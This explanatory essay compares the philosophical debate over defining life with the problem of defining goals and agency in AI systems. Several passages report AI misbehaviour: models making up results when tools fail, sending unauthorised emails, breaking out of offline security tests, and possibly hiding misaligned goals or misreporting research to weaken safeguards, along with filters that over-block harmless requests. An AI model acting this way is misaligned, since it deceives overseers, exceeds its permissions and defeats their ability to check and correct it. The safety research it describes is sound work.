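# Defining goal-directedness when all our examples come from one kind of system

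## The single-sample problem and the terms it involves

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. People judge it in one another and in animals all the time, mostly without trouble, but artificial intelligence (AI) makes the judgement harder. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to state in a risk report whether Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and it put the chance at very low. The staff who reached that verdict had learned the word "goal" as everyone does, from clear examples that were all humans or other animals.

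Journalists face the same difficulty. Chris Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026), a Scientific American article about unauthorised actions that AI agents took online, ran under a headline about agents going "rogue" with "a heap of deception". A month later, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismissed "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hides the issues that matter. Whether such words fit depends on what it takes to have a goal or to deceive someone, and researchers disagree about that.

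Biologists have long argued over a similar question about what a thing must have to be alive. Their difficulty is easier to see, so it comes first.

### Why millions of species make one sample

A biologist who wants to know what all living things have in common can choose among millions of species, but these examples support a general claim only to the extent that they are independent of one another. Someone who had met only the members of one large red-haired family might conclude that people have red hair, and meeting another forty cousins would not help.

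Life on Earth is a family in this sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* explains, biologists trace it back to a last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, by comparing nearly a hundred shared genes involved in translation, the process by which cells build proteins from genetic instructions. The evidence doesn't rule out that life started more than once on the early Earth, but everything now alive descends from LUCA.

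Biologists did not always have this problem. The philosopher Carlos Mariscal traces its history in a chapter of Steven Dick's collection *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015). For nearly two thousand years, natural philosophers assumed that life regularly arose from non-living matter. On that assumption, each kind of creature could serve as a separate test of a claim about life everywhere. In the nineteenth century, Louis Pasteur's work made spontaneous generation a marginal view, and Charles Darwin argued that species descend from earlier species. Darwin was sure only that animals came from at most four or five ancestors, and plants from as many or fewer. He inferred a single ancestor for both from an analogy that he warned might mislead. Once biologists accepted the single ancestor, their sample size fell to one. Mariscal calls this the "N = 1 problem", and Cleland (2019),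 in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, ranks it as the most significant obstacle to a theory of life everywhere.

All organisms on Earth share an elaborate biochemistry. In an essay for Time, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether its building blocks are the only ones that could ever make a living thing, or whether one ancestor happened to use one workable arrangement out of a million and pass it on. Either answer fits everything anyone has observed on Earth.

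The same reasoning applies outside biology. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, adopts a more general name for the problem, the "Small Sample Problem", which is the difficulty of working out from one or a few examples which features of a thing are essential to it. When all the known examples share one origin, we cannot tell by observation alone which features any such thing must have and which ones these examples have by historical accident.

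Mariscal's chapter illustrates the distinction with two features of life on Earth. Organisms use almost the same genetic code, a table that matches 64 three-letter sequences to 20 amino acids, the units of proteins. They also store hereditary information digitally, as a string of discrete symbols. A survey of species would find both features nearly everywhere, so it could not show which is more likely to hold for life elsewhere. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that the code is uniform because of shared ancestry. Once organisms depended on the table, changing it would have put wrong amino acids into many established proteins at once, and most such changes would have been lethal. Life that started differently could have settled on a different table. The reason for digital storage does not depend on Earth's history. Without discrete symbols, copying errors would build up over generations, just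 as a poem becomes illegible when each photocopy is made from the last. This explanation supports a general claim about heredity, and counting more species would not strengthen it. Mariscal concludes that a sample of one calls for caution but does not rule out general claims, provided their justification does not rely on the accidents of Earth's history.

### Definition, working criterion, theory and natural kind

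A strict definition states the necessary and sufficient conditions for a word to apply. "Unmarried male", for example, fails as a definition of "bachelor" because it includes baby boys and male dogs, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Attempts to define life fail in the same way. "Organised" includes geological formations, "processes energy" includes fire, and "self-sustaining" excludes parasites.

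A working criterion is a provisional test that people use to sort cases or design an experiment, without claiming that it states what the thing is. Hospitals, for example, use one for death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicians settled on whole-brain death after decades of debate, because irreversibility was the property that mattered most for their purposes. This was a decision, and it did not rest on any new fact about dying. An odd case can refute a definition, but a working criterion remains useful as long as it sorts cases well enough for its purpose.

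A theory explains why the members of a group share the properties they do, and it can also change which things belong to the group. Rusting and burning look so different that listing their visible features would not lead anyone to group them, but chemists class them together because in both a material combines with oxygen.

A natural kind is a category whose membership depends on nature rather than human convention. Water is the standard example, and philosophers who compare life with water draw large conclusions from the comparison. "Weed" is not a natural kind, because a plant becomes a weed when a gardener does not want it. Most researchers take life to be a natural kind, but the philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Rennard quotes, raised the possibility that "life" picks out "a rag-bag of items with no fundamental unity". If a category is a natural kind, researchers can discover that their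 early definition of it was wrong. They can't make that kind of discovery about a rag-bag, so it makes sense to choose whatever grouping is useful.

### Language models, agents and goals

A large language model, such as Claude, is a neural network, which is a program with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers tune these values on an enormous body of text until the model predicts well what text comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The model itself only produces text. A language-model agent combines a language model with software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it.

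*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple agent of this kind. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small grid with walls, open cells and a goal square. The model reasoned in writing, then chose to move up, down, left or right. The software moved the agent one cell, or left it in place if a wall was in the way, and the model chose again. A run ended when the agent reached the goal square or had used one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route needed. Companies now deploy similar agents that use a web browser and an email account instead of a grid, where more can go wrong. Anthropic found that, in rare cases during testing, Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails that nobody had authorised in order to complete a task.

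Broadly, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Researchers disagree about how much more the definition should require. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes this disagreement and borrows a definition from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), in which an agent can carry out increasingly complex and consequential goal-directed actions in several domains, with little outside control. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) presents a less demanding notion, minimal agency, which requires that a system be distinct from its environment, be able to start actions there independently, and have goals or norms that guide what it does.

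All of these come from an idea about people. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) traces agency and autonomy back through philosophy, psychology and political thought, where the subject was always human beings. Philosophers commonly explain an action by the agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects that AI agents are not known to have such mental states. AI researchers have mostly responded by loosening the conditions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges this and favours a functional test, under which an agent would change how it chooses actions if it learned that those actions affect the world differently. In the grid, a model that passed this test would start choosing "right" to go left if it learned that "left" now moved it right. The test doesn't mention desires, which raises the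 single-sample problem again, because desires could be essential to agency or incidental to the human case.

"Goal" can mean a goal assigned to a system or a goal the system has of its own. The experimenters assigned the goal square, but Arghal and colleagues point out that no established method exists for determining whether the model has reaching it as a goal of its own. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, worry about cases where the assigned goal and the system's own goal differ. "Misaligned", in the phrase from Anthropic's February report, refers to that difference. "Coherent" means that the goal would motivate the model consistently across many unrelated situations, and that the model would take opportunities to hide it. Anthropic treats separately a model that takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow range of situations and neither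 pursues nor conceals it elsewhere. Later research by Anthropic (2026) also distinguishes "harmful compliance", where a model does something harmful because a user asked for it, such as drafting a fraudster's letter. Such compliance reveals little about any goals of the model's own.

Deception is, roughly, causing others to believe something false. Researchers disagree about whether it also requires an intention to mislead, and the safety literature uses the word both ways. Anthropic's February report calls Opus 4.6 "locally deceptive" for its habit of making up results when a software tool fails, which anyone with the logs can check. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), "deceptive alignment" means that a model reasons towards harmful ends in a way nobody can detect and intentionally produces harmless-looking output during training, and no log would show this directly.

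### Misses and false alarms

A test for goals, or for life, can fail either by missing a real case or by raising a false alarm, which means reporting goals or life where there are none. For example, a smoke detector misses a fire if it stays silent, and raises a false alarm if it goes off over burnt toast.

Astrobiologists have to guard against both. In the 1970s, an experiment on NASA's Viking landers on Mars gave the result that was supposed to indicate life, but the other experiments on board did not support it, and scientists called the outcome inconclusive. Before astrobiologists can trust a chemical sign of life, they must rule out every non-living process that could have produced it, and they can never be certain they have thought of them all. Misses are harder to study, because nobody knows what they have overlooked. Gould wondered whether carbon-based observers would recognise life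 in the form of "pulsating sheets of silica".

A purely behavioural test can miss an AI system's goal if the system lacks the skill to reach it. An agent that never reaches the goal square in a maze may just be bad at mazes. Arghal and colleagues add a more worrying possibility, that a system with harmful goals behaves well for as long as good behaviour serves those goals. An observer who took that behaviour at face value would both credit the system with a harmless goal it does not have and miss its harmful one.

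Anthropic acknowledges that one of its own models, if it had to avoid getting caught, might do nothing suspicious for months after release, and that this clean record "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". The February verdict therefore rests in part on the separate claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the company's tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, drops the word "goals" from the corresponding claim and states instead that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, finds that much of the argument still depends on the premise that current models can do little in secret. If that premise is wrong, much of the reassuring evidence becomes weak.

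Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these, about one in fifty, and a second scan with Claude as the reviewer found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The filter was broad so that it would miss less, and almost all the transcripts it flagged contained no serious incident. Unlike a break-in, a goal that a model has not yet acted on may leave no trace in a log.

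Safety researchers cannot simply favor one kind of error, because both misses and false alarms do harm. One miss that Anthropic fears is a model that repeatedly misreports research results in small ways until staff trust a safeguard that the model can later exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's safety filters, which the company set with a wide margin, will continue to raise false alarms by blocking some harmless requests. A developer who wrongly concluded that a model had dangerous goals might withhold a useful system or retrain it to remove goals it never had.

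Few researchers have directly compared the problem of defining goals with that of defining life. People formed both concepts from a group of related organisms, so it is hard to tell which features of animal goals, such as a brain or a body to keep alive, are necessary for any goal. The two cases may differ because engineers can inspect, alter and rerun the systems they build, while astrobiologists have no second biosphere to study this way. Goal-directedness may also turn out to have more than one independent origin, unlike known life.

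## Whether to define life or wait for a theory

Anyone who builds an instrument to look for life on another planet has to decide what it should respond to, and that decision depends on some idea of what life is. Scientists and philosophers have proposed more than a hundred definitions of life, but even astrobiologists have not reached a consensus (Parke 2020, *Dimensions of life definitions*). In an argument that has shaped the debate since, Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, claimed that a definition is the wrong tool for finding out what life is, and that the dispute will go on until biologists have a general theory of living systems.

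### The argument from water

Cleland and Chyba begin by explaining that definitions analyze concepts people already have. "Fortnight" means two weeks because English speakers use it that way, and no experiment is needed to find that out. "Chair" and "bachelor" work similarly. These categories exist because people take an interest in them, so chairs have no hidden nature that a careful account of the word could miss. Mathematicians can go further and stipulate a meaning. In Euclid's geometry a triangle is a plane figure enclosed by three straight lines, and this definition holds even though nobody has ever drawn a perfectly straight line.

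Water is different because it is a natural kind. Before chemists had a theory of molecules, someone who wanted to define water could only list the properties by which people recognise it: it is wet, has no smell or taste, and quenches thirst. Such a list also covers any other liquid that resembles water closely enough. People will also draw up different lists, and they cannot tell from the lists alone whose is right. Molecular theory ended what Cleland and Chyba call "interminable bickering". Once chemists had identified water as H₂O, they could recognise it as ice, as vapour and in high-pressure solid forms that nobody meets in daily life. The identification started as a conjecture that experiments could have refuted, and chemists could not have reached it by reflecting on the word "water".

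Bats and jade show how recognisable properties can mislead. Seventeenth-century scholars debated whether bats were birds because, without an adequate understanding of the physiology of either group, a bat seemed closer to a bird than to a rodent. People used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which chemical analysis later distinguished.

On this argument, biologists who try to define life today are in the same position as people who tried to define water before molecular theory. Their definitions list the features by which we recognise life on Earth, such as metabolism and reproduction. Analysing the concept of life can organise those features, but it cannot show which of them belong to the nature of life.

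Lacking a theory is a separate difficulty from having only one sample, though the two often appear together. Early chemists could draw water from any number of rivers and wells, but they could not say what it was without a theory. Similarly, a second and a third biosphere would not by themselves settle what life is, though they would help. Cleland and Chyba can hardly imagine anything more useful for building a theory than independent life from elsewhere, or candidate living systems made in the laboratory.

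The comparison with water assumes that life is a natural kind, but Cleland and Chyba say that it may not be, in which case how people define it will always be "no more than linguistic choice". They also don't promise that a theory is possible. Their conclusion that a definition today is premature therefore applies only if life is a natural kind. Otherwise, people can have a definition as soon as they agree on one. A working criterion isn't ruled out in either case.

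Cleland (2022) concedes in *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology* that the comparison also has limits. We understand life far less well than water, and we don't yet know whether life on Earth is typical. She still wants to keep the everyday word in science, because researchers who replaced "life" with terms from the biochemistry of Earth's organisms could not ask whether something with a different chemistry was alive.

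### Mules, flames and crystals

One of the most popular definitions describes life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Walker writes in *Life doesn't have to be biological* that it came out of a working group John Rummel organised while he managed NASA's Exobiology Program. Darwinian evolution happens when individuals reproduce with heritable variations, some of which help their bearers leave more offspring than others do. Growing crystals and spreading flames do not adapt in this way, so this definition excludes them, while other definitions count them as alive.

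However, a mule is sterile and cannot take part in evolution, and nobody doubts that it is alive. A defender of the definition can reply that "life" refers to an evolving population, and that a mule is only a "living entity". Cleland and Chyba accept this only if the defender has some reason for the distinction besides saving the definition. The difficulty extends beyond mules. Abbott and Persson (2026) point out in *The problem of defining life* that no single organism evolves, whether it is fertile or not. They find the same confusion between individuals and populations in biology textbooks, which often define life by a list that includes both growth and evolutionary adaptation. Neither fits the whole list, because individuals grow but populations adapt.

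Cleland and Chyba's next case comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's hypothesis about the origin of life. Dyson suggested that the first cells were made of proteins, and that they metabolised and reproduced before nucleic acids made exact copying possible. Without exact copying, Darwinian evolution would not yet have begun. Few researchers think life on Earth began this way, but it is conceivable, here or elsewhere. Cleland and Chyba think that if explorers found such creatures, we would be unlikely to declare them lifeless because of a definition. The Darwinian definition makes the origin of life and the origin of evolution the same event by definition, although chemists and biologists are still investigating whether they were.

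Another objection is that the definition is hard to apply in practice. A lander on another planet can monitor a patch of soil for weeks or months, but evolution may take much longer to observe. The definition requires only that a system be *capable* of evolving, and it does not specify how long an observer should wait for a demonstration, or under what conditions. Cleland and Chyba do not treat this objection as decisive, since someone may find a quicker test. The word "capable" also weakens Abbott and Persson's objection that the definition is too narrow because artificial cells are unlikely to have undergone natural selection. A cell made in a laboratory may be able to evolve even though it has no evolutionary past.

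Other definitions have different counterexamples. A metabolic definition counts something as alive if it takes in material and energy, transforms them and gives off waste, but fire does all of this. A thermodynamic definition counts systems that build up order as alive, which would include growing crystals. People usually respond by calling the counterexample unimportant. Cleland and Chyba think anyone who does this is relying on a further criterion that the definition leaves out, and should state it.

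These cases refute a strict definition, but each one depends on a verdict that people already hold, that the mule is alive or that the flame is not. A theory might one day overturn some of those verdicts, just as physiology overturned the idea that bats could be birds. A counterexample therefore shows only that a definition doesn't match our present concept of life, which came from life on Earth.

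### Machery's dilemma

In *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life* (2012), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that people should give up trying to define life. Any definition must be of either the everyday concept or a scientific one. He thinks defining the everyday concept is impossible, because everyday concepts don't have necessary and sufficient conditions. People use "justice" and "knowledge" competently without agreeing on a definition of either, and "life" is the same sort of word. He considers defining a scientific concept pointless, because researchers in several disciplines study life, ask different questions about it, and arrive at definitions that suit those questions. Machery sees no reason to expect these definitions to merge into one.

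Cleland wants scientists to put their effort into finding a theory, whereas Machery's dilemma would hold even if biologists never produced one. The weaker half of the dilemma concerns the scientific concept, because the variety of definitions rules out defining life only if the aim is a single definition for everyone. Some philosophers, whom Parke calls pluralists, have dropped that aim and accept several definitions, even conflicting ones, for different research purposes. Parke observes that most of the hundred or so proposals are "working characterizations" rather than strict definitions, so they guide research in one field and need not satisfy another.

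### Smith and the planets of other stars

The philosopher Kelly Smith gave the most direct reply to Cleland in *Life is hard* (2016). Smith calls Cleland's position "definitional pessimism" and first challenges its idea of a definition. Philosophers themselves disagree about whether a good definition must state necessary and sufficient conditions and survive every counterexample, so biologists have little reason to accept that standard, which comes from logic and the physical sciences. Living things may not divide as neatly as triangles or chemical elements, and a definition with sharp edges would then misrepresent them.

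Smith also disputes the pessimists' comparison of today's biologists to medieval alchemists, who tried to define matter without the theory they needed to do so. Smith finds this comparison unfair and bad history, and prefers to compare biologists to planetary scientists before the discovery of exoplanets, which are planets that orbit other stars. Until 1992, every planet astronomers had studied orbited the Sun, so they also had a single-sample problem. Their concept of a planet was still useful, and when they found planets around other stars, they recognised them as planets.

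The comparison partly supports both sides. Some of the first exoplanets found were giants that orbit closer to their stars than Mercury does to the Sun, which astronomers who knew only the Solar System had not expected. Their expectations about planetary systems were wrong, although their concept of a planet survived. They also had a theory of gravity that applied to every star, and they could use it to predict how an unseen planet would tug on its star. Biologists have no comparable theory of life, and Cleland's argument is about that lack.

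Smith's practical argument does not depend on the history. The evidence that pessimists ask for, above all a second example of life, may be a very long time coming. Scientists will use definitions in the meantime, because they cannot design an experiment without some view of what they are looking for. If philosophers scold them for this, they will keep using definitions but stop stating them, and nobody will be able to criticise their assumptions. Smith concludes that there is "simply no viable alternative" to pursuing definitions. This may go too far, because scientists could also open their assumptions to criticism by writing down a working criterion instead of a definition.

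### What definitions do in research

Cleland, Chyba and Machery all assume that a definition of life is for sorting things into living and non-living. In *What are definitions of life good for?*, Knuuttila and Loettgers (2017) looked at how scientists use such definitions and found that sorting is often secondary.

Some definitions of life sum up a theoretical outlook. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and two colleagues based theirs on autonomy, defining living things as self-reproducing agents that maintain themselves within an evolving collective. John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley based theirs on collaboration between organisms. A virus is not alive on the first account because it has no metabolism of its own, but it is alive on the second because it uses its host's. Knuuttila and Loettgers do not think one of the definitions must be wrong. Scientists in other fields often work with conflicting models, and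 each of these definitions handles some phenomena that the other explains badly.

Other definitions help specialists from different fields work together. The term "self-sustaining" in the Darwinian definition is vague, which critics have complained about. One scientist may take it to mean metabolism, and another may include self-replication. Knuuttila and Loettgers regard this vagueness as useful because it gives chemists, physicists and biologists enough common ground for a joint project without having to settle their differences first.

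A third use is diagnostic. When an exoplanet passes in front of its star, some starlight filters through its atmosphere, where gases absorb particular colours. Astronomers who look for life this way assume little more than that living things have a metabolism that gives off gases. They can use this assumption to decide what to measure, but volcanoes and other lifeless sources may release the same gases, so to interpret a detection they also have to work out the planet's temperature, chemistry and history.

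Knuuttila and Loettgers accept that the critics made a convincing case against strict definitions of life, but they deny that most scientists were trying to give one. Much of what they call a "definition" and defend is a working criterion or a shared vocabulary, and Cleland does not object to tentative criteria. So the dispute is partly about what the word "definition" means.

Two of their other objections are substantive. The first is that Cleland puts scientists in a double bind. She tells them to give up definitions and seek a theory, then warns that any theory they build now would rest on a single example and might hold back later research. She proposes searching for unfamiliar cases first, guided by anomalies. The second objection is to the comparison with water. People once defined water by how it looks and tastes, but definitions of life already draw on theories of evolution, energy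 and chemical networks. Cleland answers that these definitions still take their conditions from current beliefs about life, which are based on life on Earth.

They also doubt that biology will ever find a formula for life as chemistry found H₂O for water. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, but members of a species vary and change over generations, and biologists have never found one definition of "species" that suits every purpose. If life resembles a species more than it resembles gold, scientists may never find such a formula.

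### Benner's definition-theory

The chemist Steven Benner tried to avoid choosing between a definition and a theory. In *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (Benner 2021), he agrees with Cleland that a list of conditions mostly records what people think is important in the one example they know. He wants an account that scientists on any planet could accept. He calls it a "definition-theory", a short statement of what life is that belongs to a wider theory with consequences of its own.

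Benner starts from what chemists can see in the laboratory. When supplied with energy, a lifeless mixture of organic compounds generally turns to tar, whereas a living system makes more of itself. Benner's theory is that organic matter can acquire the properties we value in living things only through Darwinian evolution, for which he sets three minimal conditions: a system must copy itself, the copying must produce errors, and the errors must themselves be copied. The last condition rules out growing crystals and fires, which often reproduce themselves imperfectly but rarely pass on their imperfections.

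This version avoids some of the older objections. Benner separates life as a general phenomenon from the adjective "alive", so a sterile mule is not a counterexample. He also sees no need to wait for evolution to happen, because a chemist can judge from the structure of the molecules in a sample whether they could support evolution. Benner has designed an instrument for Mars on that principle.

Cleland replied on the same page that "definition-theory" is "at best an oxymoron". A definition analyses concepts, while a theory consists of principles that explain what people observe, and Benner's single sentence resembles a definition mainly because it is short. It is also too broad, because programmers have already written software that copies itself with heritable errors. Benner could add the word "chemical", but then he would need a much fuller theory to specify which chemical mechanisms count.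 The sentence also does not explain how living things sustain themselves, which Benner deliberately set aside.

Cleland's reply also makes clear that the theory she is waiting for need not end in a tidy definition. Even the purest water contains more than H₂O molecules, since some split into ions and others join in clusters, and a single molecule can neither freeze nor boil. Chemistry explains why water expands when it freezes and dissolves so many substances, but it doesn't list conditions that all water meets and nothing else does. A theory of life might also explain what living things do and still leave the borderline cases undecided. This weakens the objection that biology is too untidy for a theory.

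She allows that Benner may have a "promising, albeit very vague" first principle for such a theory. That description seems fair. Unlike an ordinary definition, his claim that only evolution can produce lifelike chemistry could be refuted by a single organic system that reached the same complexity another way. So far, though, there is only one known case of lifelike chemistry to test the claim against.

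### Sixty-eight experts and three language models

Without a theory, one could still ask whether experts agree more than their disputes suggest. For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers from biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life in about three sentences, or to argue that nobody can. They analysed 68 answers, including two from their own team. The definitions ranged from "Living Cells and All Their Constructs", by the cell biologist František Baluška, to "information that can replicate itself", by Chris Adami. Seventeen people mentioned autonomy, agency or goal-directedness, and so explained life partly through a concept that is just as hard to define. Seven argued against a strict definition.

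The team then had three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, rate how far every pair of answers agreed, from −1 for fundamentally opposed to 1 for fully aligned. Each model rated each pair three times in each order, and the researchers averaged the 18 ratings into a single score, *r*. They converted the scores into distances with the formula *d* = √(2(1 − *r*)), which ranges from 0 for fully aligned answers to 2 for fundamentally opposed ones. A clustering program merged the closest answers, then the closest groups, until further merging would have joined clearly different ideas.

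The analysis produced eight clusters. The two largest overlap and together contain 45 of the 68 answers, or 66 per cent. A language model named one "Cognitive Autonomy", for definitions that centre on self-maintaining, goal-directed systems, and the other "Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems", for definitions that centre on order maintained by a flow of energy. Bender and colleagues see an emerging consensus here. They also conclude that life is better thought of as a continuous landscape than as a category with a boundary.

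The data support less than that. Bender and colleagues chose the participants by hand and say that the group does not represent any field, so the 66 per cent partly reflects whom they invited. A continuous rating scale from −1 to 1 will tend to produce a continuous map of opinions, whether or not life itself has a sharp boundary. The clusters also depend a good deal on which model does the rating. The models' scores correlated well, at 0.73 to 0.81, but only 53.7 per cent of pairs of experts were either grouped together by all three models or separated by all three. About 46 per cent would have matched by chance if each model had assigned the experts at random to groups of the sizes in the combined analysis.

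Adami's answer shows the effect on a single definition. The supplementary files to the journal version (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2026, Biological Theory) give the separate results. GPT-4o put Adami with eight others, including the physicist Paul Davies, under "Informational Emergence". Another grouping in the files puts him with only Andy Adamatzky and Rita Pizzi, under "Self-Replicating Systems".

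Some of the participants also argued with each other by email, and Kofman, Adami and colleagues published the exchange almost word for word in *Defining Life* in July 2026. They introduce it by saying that experts still disagree about the definition of life, and even about whether one is possible or useful.

### Scoring organisms by family resemblance

Abbott and Persson studied organisms and objects instead of questioning experts. They asked whether living things show what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance, a pattern he noticed in games. No single feature is common to all games. Solitaire has no opponent, for example, but we recognise it as a game because it resembles other card games in enough ways.

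They collected about 30 criteria for life from textbooks and research papers, among them growth, cells, DNA, movement and natural selection. Then they chose 32 test cases. Seventeen were undisputed organisms, from gut bacteria to humans, and eight were things usually called non-living, such as snowflakes, clay crystals and prions. The other seven were doubtful, including viruses, sperm and red blood cells. The two researchers scored every case on each criterion, giving it a 1 if it met the criterion and a 0 if it didn't. They ran the analysis twice, counting the doubtful cases first as living and then as non-living.

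A clustering program separated the undisputed organisms from the non-living things quite well. Among the doubtful cases, it grouped red blood cells and sperm, which met 14 or 15 criteria, with parasitic bacteria that live inside other cells. It grouped viruses, which met only slightly fewer criteria (12 or 13), with snowflakes and prions.

Abbott and Persson also tried linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted combination of criteria that best separates two groups. With the doubtful cases counted as living, it classified only 14 of the 32 cases correctly, or 44 per cent. They take this as a sign that adding information does not necessarily help to separate life from non-life. But the score is suspiciously low, since 24 of the 32 cases count as living and calling every case alive would have been right 75 per cent of the time. The method may have failed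 mainly because the dataset is too small, with only 32 cases for more than twenty criteria.

When the researchers counted the doubtful cases (viruses, sperm and red blood cells) as non-living, feeding and homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions steady, each predicted every case correctly. When they counted those cases as living, the best predictors were genes, chromosomes and self-reinforcing chemical cycles. The perfect score therefore depended on how they classified the doubtful cases, and it doesn't show that life is feeding plus homeostasis.

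The figures for natural selection are more surprising, because the Darwinian definition includes it. It hardly correlated with being alive when the doubtful cases counted as living (−0.15), and only moderately when they did not (0.40). Abbott and Persson deliberately included non-living things that meet several criteria, so a different selection would give different figures. Still, they reasonably conclude that general criteria such as order and adaptation are most likely to apply to unfamiliar life, but sorted the familiar cases badly. Narrow criteria such as enzymes did better, but might well fail on another planet.

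The study cannot show which resemblances are essential, because all seventeen undisputed organisms descend from one ancestor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anyone using this kind of approach must still explain which similarities matter, how much, and why. Abbott and Persson hope that repeated rounds with new cases and criteria will bring agreement on this. A theory of life would be another way to reach agreement.

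### What agreement among experts can show

If all 68 experts had given the same answer, we would have known that they share a concept, and we could have used the word with less risk of misunderstanding. But they all learned the concept from organisms on Earth, so their agreement would not have shown that it fits life elsewhere. The agreement of the three language models is even weaker evidence, because developers train such models on large amounts of the same human writing.

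Disagreement over how to define life is just as hard to interpret, because several explanations fit it. Cleland and Chyba expect disagreement because there is no theory of life, Machery because researchers in different disciplines ask different questions, and Knuuttila and Loettgers because definitions have different uses. Disagreement would also be unsurprising if life were not a natural kind. Dupré (2025) goes further than most and argues that we should not expect a definition of life, given that every attempt has failed, but the other views explain those failures equally well.

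More facts about a disputed case may not lead experts to agree either. Biologists have learned a great deal about viruses, but when Abbott asked 40 of them at Lund University whether viruses are alive, they split almost evenly. They gave different weight to metabolism and evolution, and a survey can measure that difference without showing who is right.

### What each side tells a working scientist

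Most biologists can ignore the debate. A microbiologist can study how a virus infects bacteria without deciding whether the virus is alive. But astrobiologists, as Parke explains, need some understanding of life to decide what to search for and to agree on when they have found it.

Cleland recommends that scientists search for life using tentative criteria they are ready to revise. She wants them to focus on evidence that could lead to a theory, and not to dismiss a strange find because it fails a definition. Abbott and Persson doubt that this is enough, because people looking for something unfamiliar still need to know what would count as life. They also don't expect a second, independent example of life soon. Laboratories usually build synthetic organisms from existing ones, and meteorites and space probes have travelled between Earth and Mars, so even life on Mars might be related to us.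 They advise scientists to keep improving their definitions now and to test them on new cases as these appear.

Smith advises scientists to state their definition of life openly, since they will be using one anyway. Knuuttila and Loettgers would choose a definition to suit the task, and would study a planet's lifeless chemistry as closely as its possible signs of life. Benner gives the most specific advice, which is to look for or make molecules that can copy their own errors. Machery would have scientists spend their time on something other than defining life. A chemist can report how a set of molecules reproduces without saying whether it is alive.

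Parke adds three choices that anyone writing a criterion should make deliberately. The first is whether life is all or nothing or comes in degrees. A mission that allows for degrees could report a system halfway between chemistry and life, while a team that treats life as all or nothing would call the same result ambiguous. The second is whether the criterion applies to individuals or to populations. An instrument might detect a single microbe in an instant but would need much longer to observe evolution directly. The third is whether to specify materials or functions. A functional criterion such as "self-reproduction with variation" leaves room for life made of anything, including software, but gives an engineer little idea of what instrument to build. A material criterion such as "contains nucleic acids" is easy to test for but could miss life with a different chemistry.

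The advice differs most after a discovery. Imagine droplets in a sample from another world that take in nutrients, grow and divide, but pass no variations on to their offspring. They are not life by Benner's account. Cleland would leave the question open and study the droplets for what they might add to a theory. A pluralist would ask what the classification was for, and Machery would describe the droplets and see no need to classify them.

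## Whether to define agency or wait for a theory

Alignment researchers have had much the same argument about agency, mostly on web forums. Some think we need a better theory before we can understand AI agents properly. Others would use existing theories, choose a definition to suit the task, or stop treating agency as something a system has. Astrobiologists can leave their dispute unsettled for longer because they have no alien organisms to classify, whereas companies already sell AI agents.

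### "We are confused about agency"

Agent foundations, a research programme that grew out of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks for mathematical principles that would hold for any agent. People in this circle often say that "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay AI development until the mathematics is further along. Cole Wyeth, who is deeply involved in this research, questions the phrase in *We are confused about agency* (2026). Being confused is worse than being ignorant or unsure, because it implies that people lack even the concepts they need to discuss the subject. Wyeth is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong description.

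The main theory in dispute is expected utility theory. It represents a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose a commuter cares only about travel time. The train always takes 30 minutes. The bus takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 90 minutes the tenth time, an average of 27, so the ideal commuter takes the bus. The theory is tidy partly because it ignores the time and memory that thinking takes. Real agents are "bounded", meaning they have limited amounts of both. An ideal chess player would calculate every line to the end of the game, which no person or computer can do.

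In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader objected that "confused" meant that the current theory of agency has enough anomalies and limitations to suggest "a much better paradigm waiting to be found", not that agency lacks a theory. The reader imagined physicists before Einstein defending their ideas of space and time by citing the accurate predictions they had made with them. Those physicists would have been mistaken, and the reader advised treating the clearest anomalies as clues to a new theory.

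Wyeth replied that Einstein began with the particular problem that observers moving at different speeds all measure the same speed of light. That looks more like working on one specific confusion than being confused in general. Outside physics, most progress does not consist of one elegant theory replacing another. Expected utility works well for ideal agents, but Wyeth sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory of bounded ones.

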